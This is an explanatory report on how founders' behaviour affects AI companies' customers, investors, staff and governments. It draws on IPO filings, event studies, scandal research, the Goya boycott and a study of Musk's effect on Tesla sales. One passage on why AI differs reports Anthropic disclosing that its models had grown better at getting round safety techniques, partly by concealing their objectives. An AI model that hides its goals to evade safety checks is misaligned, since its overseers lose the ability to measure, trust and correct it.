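# How founders' public behaviour affects AI companies: customers, investors, staff and governments

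## What is meant by founder conduct, and how could it affect an AI company?

Founder conduct is what a company's founder says and does in public, and any private behaviour that reporters reveal, apart from ordinary business decisions. The term also covers a chief executive whom people identify with a company as closely as they would a founder, such as Elon Musk, who joined the carmaker Tesla a year after two engineers started it.

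People who deal with a company may treat it differently because of a founder's public behaviour. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite business, which now also owns the AI developer xAI, told investors this before it sold shares to the public in 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the "actions and statements" of Musk and his other ventures could help or harm its business, its relations with customers and regulators, and its share price, even if they have no direct bearing on SpaceX.

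The sentence comes from a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. In the United States, the prospectus is part of Form S-1 and must list the company's risks. Lawyers tend to include many risks because shareholders find it harder to sue over one they knew about. The sentence is therefore evidence that SpaceX thought an effect possible, but not of how large it might be. Phillips (2026), in *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight*, concluded from it that Musk is a bigger threat to shareholders than an exploding rocket, but SpaceX did not rank its risks, and it allowed for gains as well as losses. Still, the warning goes beyond the usual boilerplate. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the AI developer Anthropic also listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among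 the risks to its business.

### The leaders and their companies

- Elon Musk founded and runs SpaceX. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX went public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to The Daily Record's *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026), and Musk kept about 82% of the votes.
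- Musk also runs Tesla, a listed company that owned about 19 million SpaceX shares when SpaceX filed to go public, as Phillips noted.
- Sam Altman co-founded and runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A restructuring in October 2025 left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control and Microsoft with a large stake.
- Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, founded Anthropic with five colleagues. It makes the Claude models, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026.
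- Jensen Huang co-founded and runs Nvidia, the listed company whose chips train and run most large AI models.
- Mark Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta, the listed owner of Facebook and Instagram, which also develops AI models.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. On other matters put to a general shareholder vote, a company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes through a single share with no right to profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets these terms as letting the founders run Anthropic more or less indefinitely and, with the employees' support, overrule the trust. So the founders' control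 of Anthropic is comparable to Musk's control of SpaceX, but seven people share it, and six would remain if one were disgraced.

### Four kinds of conduct

The most visible kind of founder conduct is public speech and political action, such as posts, interviews, donations, campaign appearances and government jobs. Musk served as a senior adviser to the US president. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, an unusual public statement for a chief executive to make about his own industry.

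Feuds are quarrels with named people, rivals or authorities, and they can harm a founder's other companies. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* describes one from 2024, when Brazilian courts ordered X to suspend several accounts. Musk announced that he would defy the order and attacked the judge, Alexandre de Moraes, on X. Brazil's Supreme Court then ordered internet providers to block X and froze the assets of Starlink, the satellite internet service of SpaceX, which did not own X at the time. The government eventually seized $3.3 million from the two businesses. SpaceX warned investors in 2026 that the same thing could happen again.

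Personal scandal covers private behaviour that becomes public, such as an affair with a subordinate, drug use or an arrest. Most such behaviour has no obvious link to the product, and it matters for this report only when a board, a customer or an official acts on it.

Lack of candour with boards or investors means misleading them or withholding information they need. OpenAI's directors gave this as their reason for dismissing Altman in November 2023, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within five days, and WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to review the episode, concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

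A single act can be more than one kind of conduct. When Musk posted in 2018 that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, he was speaking in public, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, also accused him of misleading investors. He settled with the regulator without admitting wrongdoing, and a jury later cleared him in a shareholder lawsuit.

Founder conduct does not include company decisions that merely carry a founder's name. Headlines attribute price rises, lay-offs and product launches to "Musk" or "Altman", but customers would have the same reason to object if an obscure manager had made the same choice. A rough test is whether people would still react if an unknown chief executive took the same step without comment. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a hard case. As Nolan describes it, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its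 models for any lawful purpose, a term that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The refusal counts as a company decision because the Pentagon would have had the same dispute with any chief executive who refused those terms. Amodei's public statements about the dangers of AI are founder conduct. Officials heard both, and their reactions to each are hard to separate.

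### Three routes from conduct to results

A reputational effect is a change in how customers, investors, staff or officials treat a company because of what they have come to believe about it or its leader. Founder conduct can cause such a change in three ways, each of which leads to different predictions.

It can give evidence about qualities that outsiders cannot see, honesty above all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital choosing an AI supplier thinks there is a 10% chance that the company hides safety problems. Suppose also that a leader who hides such problems has a 40% chance of facing a public accusation from the board that he misled it, while an honest leader has a 5% chance of facing one through a misunderstanding. When the accusation comes, the hospital should revise its estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability:

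(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.040 ÷ 0.085 ≈ 47%

Honest and dishonest leaders go through messy divorces about equally often, so a messy divorce should leave the estimate at 10%. The damage by this route depends on how much more common the conduct is among leaders with something to hide, not on how much publicity it gets. Lack of candour is therefore the most damaging of the four kinds.

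A founder's conduct can also make buying from a company, or working there, a statement of values. Customers who think the product is excellent may still leave to avoid seeming to support the founder. Others may start buying to show support, which researchers call a buycott. If the two groups are of similar size, total sales hardly change, even though many of the customers are different. Political speech affects companies mainly in this way. The effect is probably strongest where other people can see the choice, so it should be stronger for a car, which neighbours notice, than for a chatbot subscription, which hardly anyone knows about. A job is also more public than a subscription, so the effect is worth looking for among staff even where customers seem indifferent.

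Finally, a founder's conduct can increase key-person risk, which is the risk that a company will suffer if one particular person leaves or cannot work. A scandal or feud can lead a board to dismiss the founder or a regulator to bar them, or it can take up their working hours. SpaceX describes itself as "highly dependent" on Musk, has no key-person life insurance on him, and warns that finding a successor could be slow and uncertain. Musk also gives SpaceX only part of his time, since he runs Tesla and is involved in the brain-implant company Neuralink and the tunnelling firm The Boring Company.

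This last route makes share prices harder to interpret. After a scandal, the price can fall because investors think badly of the founder, or because they admire him and fear that he will have to go. If shareholders think he is a poor manager, a scandal that threatens to remove him might even push the price up.

### Why AI might be different

Buyers can check much about an AI model, including its accuracy, speed and price, but they cannot see whether the developer deletes conversations as promised, or how the model would behave in an untried situation. Developers' own knowledge is incomplete too. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, in part by concealing their objectives. According to Nolan, the company also said that its ability to measure how well the models are aligned, meaning how closely their behaviour matches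 what their makers intend, "may decline as a result". In other industries, insurance can partly substitute for trust, but Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A cautious buyer therefore has to rely on the word of the people in charge, so evidence about their honesty matters more than it would for a product the buyer could test fully.

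An obvious weakness of this argument is that buyers may care far more about the qualities they can test. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered slow for the company. He attributed the slowdown to disappointing Claude releases, a strong rival model from OpenAI and trouble over data retention, while others had raised seasonal demand as a possible cause. Data handling is on that list, so buyers do care about at least one quality they cannot inspect. But anyone attributing a change in an AI company's sales to its founder must first rule out the effect of the latest model releases, which come every few months.

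Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors who tolerate a leader's behaviour. This is also often harder in technology companies, where many founders hold dual-class shares. These give some holders, usually the founder, many more votes per share than others. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) places Anthropic's five classes of stock in the same tradition. People who cannot remove the leader can still sell their shares, stop buying the company's products or resign, so a reaction is most likely to appear in share prices, sales and departures.

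Governments are both customers and overseers of these companies, so an official who dislikes a founder may be able to cancel a contract, delay a licence or open an investigation, whereas a consumer can withhold a subscription. US government work brings in roughly a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, according to Washington Technology, so a falling-out between Musk and the administration could be expensive. But SpaceX also warned that foreign governments and companies might avoid a supplier they saw as aligned with Washington or its military. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning of the opposite problem, that its position on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

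### How an event study works

Researchers who want to know what investors made of a founder's behaviour usually run an event study, a method that measures how far a share price moved around a piece of news beyond what the market's movement would explain. The share-price movement left over is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and b is its usual sensitivity to the market. To estimate them, the researcher fits a straight line to the share's daily returns against those of a market index, using a period before the news that often runs from several months to a year. The slope of the line is b and its intercept is a. A b of 1.5 means that the share typically falls 1.5% when the market falls 1%.

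Suppose an AI company is worth $200 billion, with a = 0.02% and b = 1.5, and its founder insults a large customer in a television interview.

| Day | Market return | Share's actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the interview | −1.0% | −4.0% | 0.02 + 1.5 × (−1.0) = −1.48% | −2.52% |
| Next day | +0.5% | +1.5% | 0.02 + 1.5 × 0.5 = +0.77% | +0.73% |

The two abnormal returns add up to −1.79%, or about $3.6 billion, less than half the 4%, or $8 billion, that a newspaper would report the interview had cost shareholders. Even the smaller drop may be chance. If the part of the share's daily movement that the market does not explain is typically around 2%, as it can be for a volatile technology company, then the unexplained movement over two days is typically about 2.8%, and a drop of 1.79% is unremarkable. For a steadier share, with unexplained movement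 of around 0.5% a day, the same drop would stand out. Researchers deal with this by averaging over many companies and events, which is hardly possible with only a handful of AI founders.

Overlapping news also makes the effect hard to measure. Phillips noted that Tesla's shares fell 5.7% in one week of May 2026. In the same week there were two robotaxi crashes in Austin and a recall of 14,575 cars, and SpaceX's disclosures about Musk were attracting attention. The formula removes the market's movement from the fall, but it cannot separate the effects of these events. Leaks can also lead the study to understate the effect, because if insiders or journalists knew the story some days earlier, part of the fall came before the official date. Starting the count earlier helps, but it also lets in more unrelated news.

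The largest obstacle to calculating abnormal returns in AI has been the lack of daily prices. OpenAI had no listed shares when its board dismissed Altman. Anthropic's shares closed their first day just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That looks like a large abnormal return, but nobody can calculate it, because a and b are estimated from past prices and a newly listed share has none. By 4 December 2026 Anthropic had traded for eleven sessions, still far too few to estimate either. SpaceX has about six months of prices, but they reflect rockets and satellites as well as xAI, so a reaction to the AI business alone would be hard to find.

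## What have studies of executives in other industries found?

Studies of older industries can use share prices from hundreds of scandals at listed companies, data that the AI industry lacks. Most of this research covers wrongdoing by companies rather than founders' conduct, but it shows which kinds of bad news change how customers and investors treat a company.

### Accounting fraud and pollution

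Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. For each, they added up the abnormal returns on the days when news of the case came out, from the first sign of trouble, such as an auditor's departure, to the final settlement. The first sign cut the average company's value by 25% in a day. Over the whole case, the 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38%.

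Part of this loss only corrected a share price that false accounts had inflated, and part reflected the fines and damages that investors expected the company to pay. The remainder is the reputational penalty:

reputational penalty = loss in market value − correction of the inflated price − fines and damages

For each dollar of inflated value, the average company lost that dollar and a further $3.08. Legal penalties accounted for $0.36 of the extra loss and lost reputation for $2.71, or about two-thirds of the total $4.08 loss. The reputational loss reflects investors' expectation that customers will buy less and that suppliers and lenders will ask for better terms.

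The penalty was larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are promises that a court could not easily enforce, such as a software maker's assurance that it will keep improving a product. AI developers make many such promises, so if the result carries over, their reputations should be worth more than those of companies that make few.

The estimated reputational penalty may be too high because it is a remainder, so it includes anything else that investors learned on those days, such as that the managers were incompetent. It may be too low because many companies left the stock exchange before their case ended, and the figures omit their later losses. The sample also contains only companies that got caught.

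Polluters lose much less. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental law lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties would explain. According to a summary by the investment manager Mirova, the sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. The first press report of an allegation cut the share price by 1.69% on average. After leaving out cases that reached the press only at settlement, the researchers attributed about a fifth of the loss to reputation, too little to distinguish from zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer cases and still found no significant reputational penalty, even though social media, which came after the original data, might have made the public less forgiving.

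The usual explanation for the difference is that accounting fraud deceives people who deal with the company directly, while pollution mostly harms outsiders. Lenders have reason to charge a higher interest rate to a company that has lied to its lenders before. But if a paint company poisons a distant river, its customers may be disgusted without having any reason to expect worse paint.

Fraud and pollution differ in many other ways, so comparing them provides only weak evidence for this explanation. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, tested it more directly, using British companies that financial regulators had punished between 2001 and January 2011. British regulators at the time normally said nothing until a case was over, then announced the offence and the penalty together. The researchers could therefore measure the reaction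 to a single announcement, whereas in American cases the news comes out over years. They removed every case in which the story had leaked or other company news came out at the same time, which left 40. The table shows their averages as a share of each company's market value, with the share-price change measured over three days.

| Who was harmed | Cases | Share-price change | Fine | Compensation | Reputational effect |
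|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | −2.31% |
| Outsiders | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | none | +0.43% |

Companies that had mis-sold products or kept news from their shareholders suffered a clear loss. Those that had failed to stop money laundering, or had traded to move the price of other companies' shares, did not, even though their fines were slightly larger. The small rise in the last row could easily be due to chance. Armour and colleagues also tested whether the losses might just be the profits a company gives up when it stops cheating. If so, offences that had made money, such as misleading advertisements, should have led to larger losses than offences that had not, such as poor protection of customers' confidential data. They found no significant difference.

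Forty cases is a small sample, and 29 of the companies were financial firms, which depend on trust more than most. With only 14 cases of harm to outsiders, the study could also have missed a modest penalty. Even so, its results match those of the American work.

This pattern is a second reason to expect that founders harm their companies most when they lack candour, because that deceives people who deal with the company. An offensive post about people who aren't customers should do the company little harm. Insulting the company's own customers falls somewhere in between, because it gives them reason to take offence but not to expect a worse product.

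### Personal misbehaviour

Share prices tend to fall after news of an executive's affair or drunken arrest, even though such behaviour harms nobody who deals with the company. *The Consequences of Managerial Indiscretions* (Walkling, Cline and Yore, 2017) examined 219 cases in which an executive was accused of dishonesty, substance abuse, sexual misadventure or violence unconnected with the business. Companies lost an average of 1.6% of their market value, or $110 million, when the news came out. The average loss was 4.1%, or $226 million, when the accused was the chief executive.

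After a chief executive was accused, companies gained fewer major new customers and joint-venture partners, and their profit margins and returns on assets fell. Companies with accused executives were also more likely to manipulate their earnings, or to face fraud charges and shareholder lawsuits over unrelated matters.

This last finding helps explain why investors cared, because a lie about a degree or a criminal record may be a sign that the company's accounts are unreliable too. Drexel University's *Sex, Lies and Indiscretions by Executives Can Cost Their Firms Millions* (2018) found that the same kind of news moved share prices less in industries with a poor record of following federal rules, presumably because investors already expected less integrity there. If that is right, a founder who has behaved outrageously for years has already lowered investors' expectations, so the next outrage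 should hurt the share price less than the first.

The study cannot show what caused the later decline in business. The scandal might have driven customers away or distracted the chief executive, or weak supervision might have led to both the scandal and the poor results. The sample also leaves out misbehaviour that never became public, which may have had no effect on business.

Larcker and Tayan, in *Scoundrels in the C-Suite*, looked at 38 cases between 2000 and 2015 in which a chief executive's questionable but not strictly illegal behaviour received more than ten mentions in the news. Over three days, the share price fell by an average of 3.1% relative to the market. The median fall was only 1.1%, so a few large drops account for much of the average. Hewlett-Packard's shares, for example, fell almost 9% after reports about its chief executive's relationship with a contractor. Eleven of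 the 38 share prices rose relative to the market, compared with about 19 that would be expected to rise if the news had no effect. Scandals therefore seem to lower share prices on the whole, but an investor could not safely predict a fall in any particular case.

About a third of the cases involved lying to the board or shareholders over personal matters. If the theory about counterparties is right, these cases should have hurt share prices most, but Larcker and Tayan found no relationship between the type of behaviour and the share-price reaction. They warned that 38 cases are too few to measure such a relationship reliably. Only five cases (13%) involved controversial public statements, the behaviour most similar to a founder's political posts.

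Larcker and Tayan also found that 45% of the companies later had a significant governance problem unrelated to the original story, such as an accounting restatement or a bankruptcy. They had no comparison group of companies with better-behaved leaders, so this is weak evidence that a leader's bad behaviour predicts further problems. Many ordinary companies also face a lawsuit or a shareholder revolt over several years.

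Boards seem to punish personal scandals more severely than the share-price losses would justify. Greenhalgh (2025), in *Personal Scandals Sink CEOs More Often Than Financial Misconduct*, describes research by Michael Nalick, a management scholar at the University of Denver, who compared 59 cases of personal misconduct by chief executives with 324 of financial misconduct. Boards fired the chief executive in most of the personal cases, while roughly half of those involved in financial scandals kept their jobs, even though accounting fraud costs shareholders far more than personal misconduct does. Nalick thinks the difference comes from how newsworthy personal scandals are.

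In Larcker and Tayan's sample, 58% of the chief executives lost their jobs. But in *The Market Price of Managerial Indiscretions* (2018), Cline, Walkling and Yore report that most of the accused executives in their sample kept theirs, and infer that boards thought these people were worth more than the harm they had done. The results probably differ because Cline and his co-authors included executives below the top job, while Larcker and Tayan required a certain amount of press coverage. Accused executives who stayed earned around $400,000 less afterwards.

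Share prices hardly moved in response to the dismissals in Larcker and Tayan's sample, with a mean fall of 0.8% and a median rise of 0.1%. That is some evidence against a large key-person risk, although investors might value a famous founder more highly than a hired manager. A board may also reverse a dismissal. The student-loan company First Marblehead dismissed its founder for giving expensive gifts to employees of a major client, then rehired him three years later to improve its results.

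### Political statements

Political statements probably affect sales mainly through whether customers agree with the speaker. Toffel and Chatterji (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism*, ran the first experiments on the question, using the example of Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. Cook had criticised an Indiana religious-freedom law that opponents thought would permit discrimination against gay people. Respondents who read about his criticism were more interested in buying Apple products than those who read about his business philosophy or read nothing, and the increase was greatest among supporters of same-sex marriage.

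However, people who say they would buy an iPhone may not do so. *Values and visibility* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which 1,198 consumers chose between receiving a product and receiving cash. Some saw only ordinary product information, while others also read a statement by the company's chief executive supporting gun rights. Demand fell among those who disagreed with him.

The experiment is also evidence against the expectation that a founder's politics harm visible products, such as cars, much more than private purchases, such as chatbot subscriptions. Half of the participants were aware that someone they knew would see their choice, and the fall was about the same in both halves. However, participants saw the chief executive's statement just before they chose. Outside a laboratory, a visible product may still suffer more, if only because seeing it reminds people of the controversy.

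In a draft of *CEO Activism and Firm Value*, Mkrtchyan, Sandvik and Zhu (2021) found that share prices rose on average after chief executives spoke out on social and political issues, and that their companies had higher valuations. They attributed this to more productive staff. Analysts may also learn something from such statements, as their forecasts became more accurate on average, according to *The Informational Value of CEO Activism* (2026).

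These averages reveal little about a founder who posts whatever comes to mind, because most chief executives choose their causes carefully. *Strategic CEO Activism in Polarized Markets* notes that chief executives who speak out mostly donate to Republicans, yet their statements lean Democratic. It investigates whether they are catering to their customers. If so, the favourable results come largely from leaders who told their customers what they wanted to hear. A chief executive who contradicted customers' views would be a better comparison for a reckless founder.

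### What shoppers say and what they do

In July 2020, Robert Unanue, chief executive of Goya, a family-owned maker of Latin American food, praised President Trump at the White House. Several Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a campaign to buy Goya's products. Goya looked like it had the most to lose of 300 leading packaged-goods brands, because its customers were the most concentrated in Democratic-leaning counties.

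Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, found that Goya's sales rose by 22% overall and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties. The increase disappeared within three weeks. Latino shoppers, Goya's core customers, did not significantly reduce their purchases. The boycott had a small effect in heavily Democratic counties, where, according to SciTechDaily, it lasted up to eight weeks, longer than the buycott there.

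News coverage and the company's own account were both poor guides to what happened to Goya's sales. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023) reports that 18 of the more than 1,500 stories with Goya in the headline mentioned the buycott. Unanue claimed that sales had risen by 1,000%. The researchers instead used the shopping records of 33,486 households that had bought a Goya product at least once in 2019 or 2020, and adjusted for price changes, holidays and the extra cooking people did during the pandemic.

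Goya's small customer base explains part of the result. Only about 7% of American households bought Goya regularly and could therefore boycott it, while everybody else could join the buycott. In the two weeks after Unanue's remarks, 16.9% of Goya's buyers were buying it for the first time. By the same reasoning, a company that already sells to most households has many customers to lose and few to gain, so it should do worse when its leader causes offence.

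Regular customers also had reasons to stay, such as Goya's adobo seasoning, which has no close substitute. The buycotters risked little, because a tin of beans is cheap and they could return to their old brand the next week. Tuchman suggested that buycotts of expensive products may be weaker, since buyers have more to lose. She also pointed out that news coverage may have worked as advertising, so some of the new customers may have had no political motive.

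Goya is only one company, and it has no outside shareholders who could react. But in Tuchman's later data, Spotify, the music-streaming service, also kept gaining subscribers through a boycott. Spotify's position is closer to an AI company's because it sells a digital subscription that people can cancel in a minute.

Shoppers describe their own behaviour differently in surveys. *CEOs behaving badly put customers off* (Scott, 2026) reports a survey by the business publication Raconteur and the research company Attest on how people react when they disagree with something a chief executive says or does. About 48% said they would buy less from the company, and 44% said they would stop buying altogether. Only 7.6% said they would not change their habits.

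These numbers look too high even as a record of opinions. In the same survey, just 49% said they would feel uncomfortable buying from a company whose founder or chief executive had expressed a view or acted in a way they disagreed with, so it is hard to see why 92% would cut their spending. Perhaps only the uncomfortable half answered the question about spending. In that case about 45% of all respondents would cut their spending, which is still far more than the Goya boycott achieved.

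Much of the remaining gap may come from inattention rather than insincerity. Survey respondents were told to imagine that they had noticed the behaviour and disagreed with it, and were not asked how they would react to a leader they agreed with. Real shoppers often miss the story or forget it before they reach the shelf, and they may like the product they would have to give up. The gun-rights experiment removed these obstacles by showing people the statement as they chose and offering cash as an alternative, and people did act on their disagreement. A boycott is therefore most likely to work where customers hear about the founder constantly and can switch to something equally good.

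### Companies that founders run

Studies of scandals start with people who got into trouble, so they cannot show what companies gain from having forceful founders. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach's *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (2009) examined large listed US companies, about 11% of which still had their founder as chief executive. An equal investment in each founder-led company from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3% a year. The advantage was still 4.4% a year after adjusting for industry and for the characteristics of the companies and their chief executives. The founder-led companies also spent more on research and development.

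A 4.1% loss from a chief executive's personal scandal is about the same size as one year of the founder advantage. If both numbers applied to the same company, shareholders could reasonably accept a scandal every few years to keep the founder. But the comparison is rough. The scandal figure comes mostly from a different set of companies, and founders may not be the cause of the advantage, because those who do badly often lose the job before their company grows large enough to be included in such a sample.

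Research on start-ups suggests that this selection matters. According to Sessa's *Fall From Grace*, Yan Zhang of Rice University found that more than half of the start-ups that received venture capital between 1995 and 2013 had replaced their founder by the time they went public. The chief executives whom venture capital funds replaced tended to be those with the least management experience, and the change raised the company's value at flotation and its performance soon afterwards. The founders who still run large listed companies are therefore those whom investors were content to keep or could not remove.

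In *It's All about Me* (2007), Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick studied narcissism in 111 chief executives in the computer hardware and software industries between 1992 and 2004. They measured it indirectly, by signs such as the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, how often he said "I" in interviews, and how much more he earned than the next-best-paid executive. Companies with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more often, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme and more variable results. On average, though, they did no better or worse than the others.

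Companies with such leaders do no worse on average, but their results are more volatile. A shareholder with a wide portfolio can ignore the volatility, while an employee with one job, or a customer who depends on one supplier, cannot. The study's measures are indirect, and a large photograph of a leader in a company report may reflect the designer's taste. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since bold companies may choose flamboyant leaders.

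### Uber and WeWork

Two well-known cases show how easily founder conduct gets mixed up with business problems. In January 2017, New York taxi drivers stopped serving Kennedy airport in protest against President Trump's order barring travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. Uber, the ride-hailing company, switched off surge pricing, the higher fares it charges at busy times. Critics accused it of trying to profit from the strike, and the hashtag #DeleteUber spread. Uber reported in its 2019 prospectus that hundreds of thousands of consumers stopped using its service within days.

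The pricing change was a business decision, but people were also angry that Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, sat on an advisory council of Trump's, which he left a few days later. The prospectus mentions only the accusation of profiteering. Unlike Goya's customers, Uber's could replace the product at once, because Lyft offered almost the same service through another app. But the people who left during #DeleteUber were a small share of Uber's tens of millions of users, and its revenue roughly doubled that year, from $3.8 billion to $7.9 billion.

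A former engineer did Kalanick far more damage that February, when she published an account of sexual harassment at Uber and of managers who ignored her complaints. He called the behaviour she described abhorrent and ordered an investigation, but more accusations about the company's culture followed, and he resigned under pressure from investors in June. Uber's operating loss of about $3 billion in 2018 is reason enough for its weak share price after its 2019 flotation. Sessa treats the weak price as part of the story of Kalanick's fall, but Kalanick had resigned almost two years before the flotation.

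The behaviour of Adam Neumann, WeWork's co-founder and chief executive, became public at the same time as the company's finances. WeWork took long leases on offices and rented them out for short periods. Sessa recounts that its valuation fell from $47 billion to $8 billion before it abandoned its stock market flotation in late 2019. Neumann held retreats with tequila and marijuana and spent $60 million of company money on a jet. He also collected rent from WeWork on buildings he partly owned, and a company he managed charged WeWork nearly $6 million for the right to the word "We".

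The parties probably mattered least. Neumann's rent and trademark deals were with the company whose shares he was asking the public to buy, so they belong with the conduct that harms counterparties, and investors had good reason to wonder what else he might charge the company for. But the prospectus also showed that WeWork had lost about as much as it took in the year before, and that it owed rent for years ahead whether or not its tenants stayed. Even an honest and sober founder would have struggled to sell shares in that business at a $47 billion valuation. Neumann left with an exit package that Sessa puts at $1.7 billion, and WeWork kept losing money without him until it filed for bankruptcy in November 2023.

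## Did Elon Musk's politics cost Tesla sales?

Musk's politics very probably cost Tesla sales, though how many is uncertain. Goya's sales rose after its chief executive praised Trump, but Tesla had more to lose because Democratic areas bought far more Teslas than Republican ones and Musk was moving to the right. In October 2022 he bought Twitter, now X, then dismissed much of its staff and relaxed the moderation of far-right posts. He gave about $300 million to Republican candidates in the 2024 election. In early 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut staff and spending across the federal government for President Trump.

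*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to count the lost sales. The four Yale economists concluded that Tesla would have sold between 1 million and 1.26 million more cars in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025 without Musk's "polarizing and partisan actions". They cite NBC polls in which the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025, while the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30% to 75%.

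### Comparing Democratic and Republican counties

The economists bought monthly counts of newly registered electric and hybrid cars in each US county from S&P Global. They used data from March 2020, when Tesla's Model Y reached the market, to April 2025, and divided each count by the number of vehicles in the county. They measured a county's politics by the Democratic share of its two-party vote, averaged over the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections.

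Comparing Tesla's total sales before and after October 2022 would blame Musk for everything else that changed, such as prices and interest rates. The economists therefore began with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in a group exposed to something with the change in a group less exposed to it. Here the exposed group is Democrats, whom Musk's politics were likely to offend. With invented numbers for two counties, the calculation looks like this:

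| Monthly Tesla registrations per 10,000 vehicles | Before October 2022 | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic county | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Republican county | 3 | 4 | +1 |

The estimated effect is −1 − (+1) = −2. We use the change in the Republican county to estimate how sales in the Democratic one would have changed without Musk, so a price cut that added one sale in each county would not affect the result. The estimate is right only if sales in both counties would otherwise have changed by the same amount, an assumption economists call parallel trends. If the Democratic county's lead had been growing by 2 a year before October 2022, then without Musk it would have grown from 7 to 9, putting the county's sales at 13. The true effect would then be −4, twice the first estimate.

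For thousands of counties and 62 months, the equation is:

Yᵢₜ = βₜDᵢ + ηᵢ + μₛₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is the number of new Teslas per 10,000 vehicles in county i in month t, and D is the county's Democratic share. The term η accounts for anything permanent about the county, such as its wealth. The term μ accounts for anything that affected every county in state s equally that month, such as a state subsidy, and ε is the remaining random variation. The coefficient β measures how much larger a wholly Democratic county's lead over a wholly Republican one, in new Teslas per 10,000 vehicles, was than in October 2022, the economists' baseline month.

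The parallel trends assumption did not hold. β rose steadily until October 2022, which means Democrats were adopting Teslas faster than Republicans, and it began to fall soon afterwards. For other makers' electric and hybrid cars, β kept rising, and faster than before. Tesla's position in Democratic areas had clearly changed, but this equation could not measure by how much.

### Estimating the lost sales

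The economists estimated the size of the loss in two other ways. Their linear model assumes that the trend from before October 2022 would have continued in a straight line:

Yᵢₜ = γtDᵢ + δ(t − z)Dᵢ + ηᵢ + μₛₜ + εᵢₜ

Here z is October 2022, and the δ term counts as zero until then. Before that month, the lead of a wholly Democratic county over a wholly Republican one grew by 0.147 Teslas per 10,000 vehicles each month (γ). Afterwards it shrank by 0.048 a month. The difference between the two trends, δ = −0.195, is what the model attributes to Musk. The economists then added the missing cars back to each county's actual sales:

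lost sales in a month = 0.195 × months since October 2022 × Democratic share × (vehicles ÷ 10,000)

In a county with 500,000 vehicles and a Democratic share of 60%, Tesla would have lost about 176 sales in April 2025 (0.195 × 30 × 0.6 × 50). Adding up all counties and months gives 1.024 million lost sales. The same calculation for other electric and hybrid cars gave a gain of 0.191 per month, against Tesla's loss of 0.195, so rivals sold about 98 more of these cars for every 100 sales Tesla lost.

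A triple-difference model does not rely on the straight line. It uses the first equation again, but Y is now Tesla's registrations minus those of other electric and hybrid cars. The subtraction removes any general rise in Democrats' demand for such cars. Before October 2022, the gap between Tesla and its rivals was changing in much the same way in Democratic and Republican counties, especially in the final year, so the parallel-trends assumption looked reasonable here. But a buyer who switches from Tesla to a rival lowers the difference by two, because Tesla loses one registration and the rival gains one. The economists therefore halved the result, assuming that every lost Tesla sale went to a rival. If some of those buyers bought no electric or hybrid car, Tesla's loss would be larger than they reported.

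| | Linear model | Triple-difference model |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas not sold | 1.024 million | 1.255 million |
| As a share of Teslas actually sold | 67% | 83% |
| Extra sales for rivals | 1.002 million | 1.255 million |
| As a share of rivals' actual sales | 17% | 22% |

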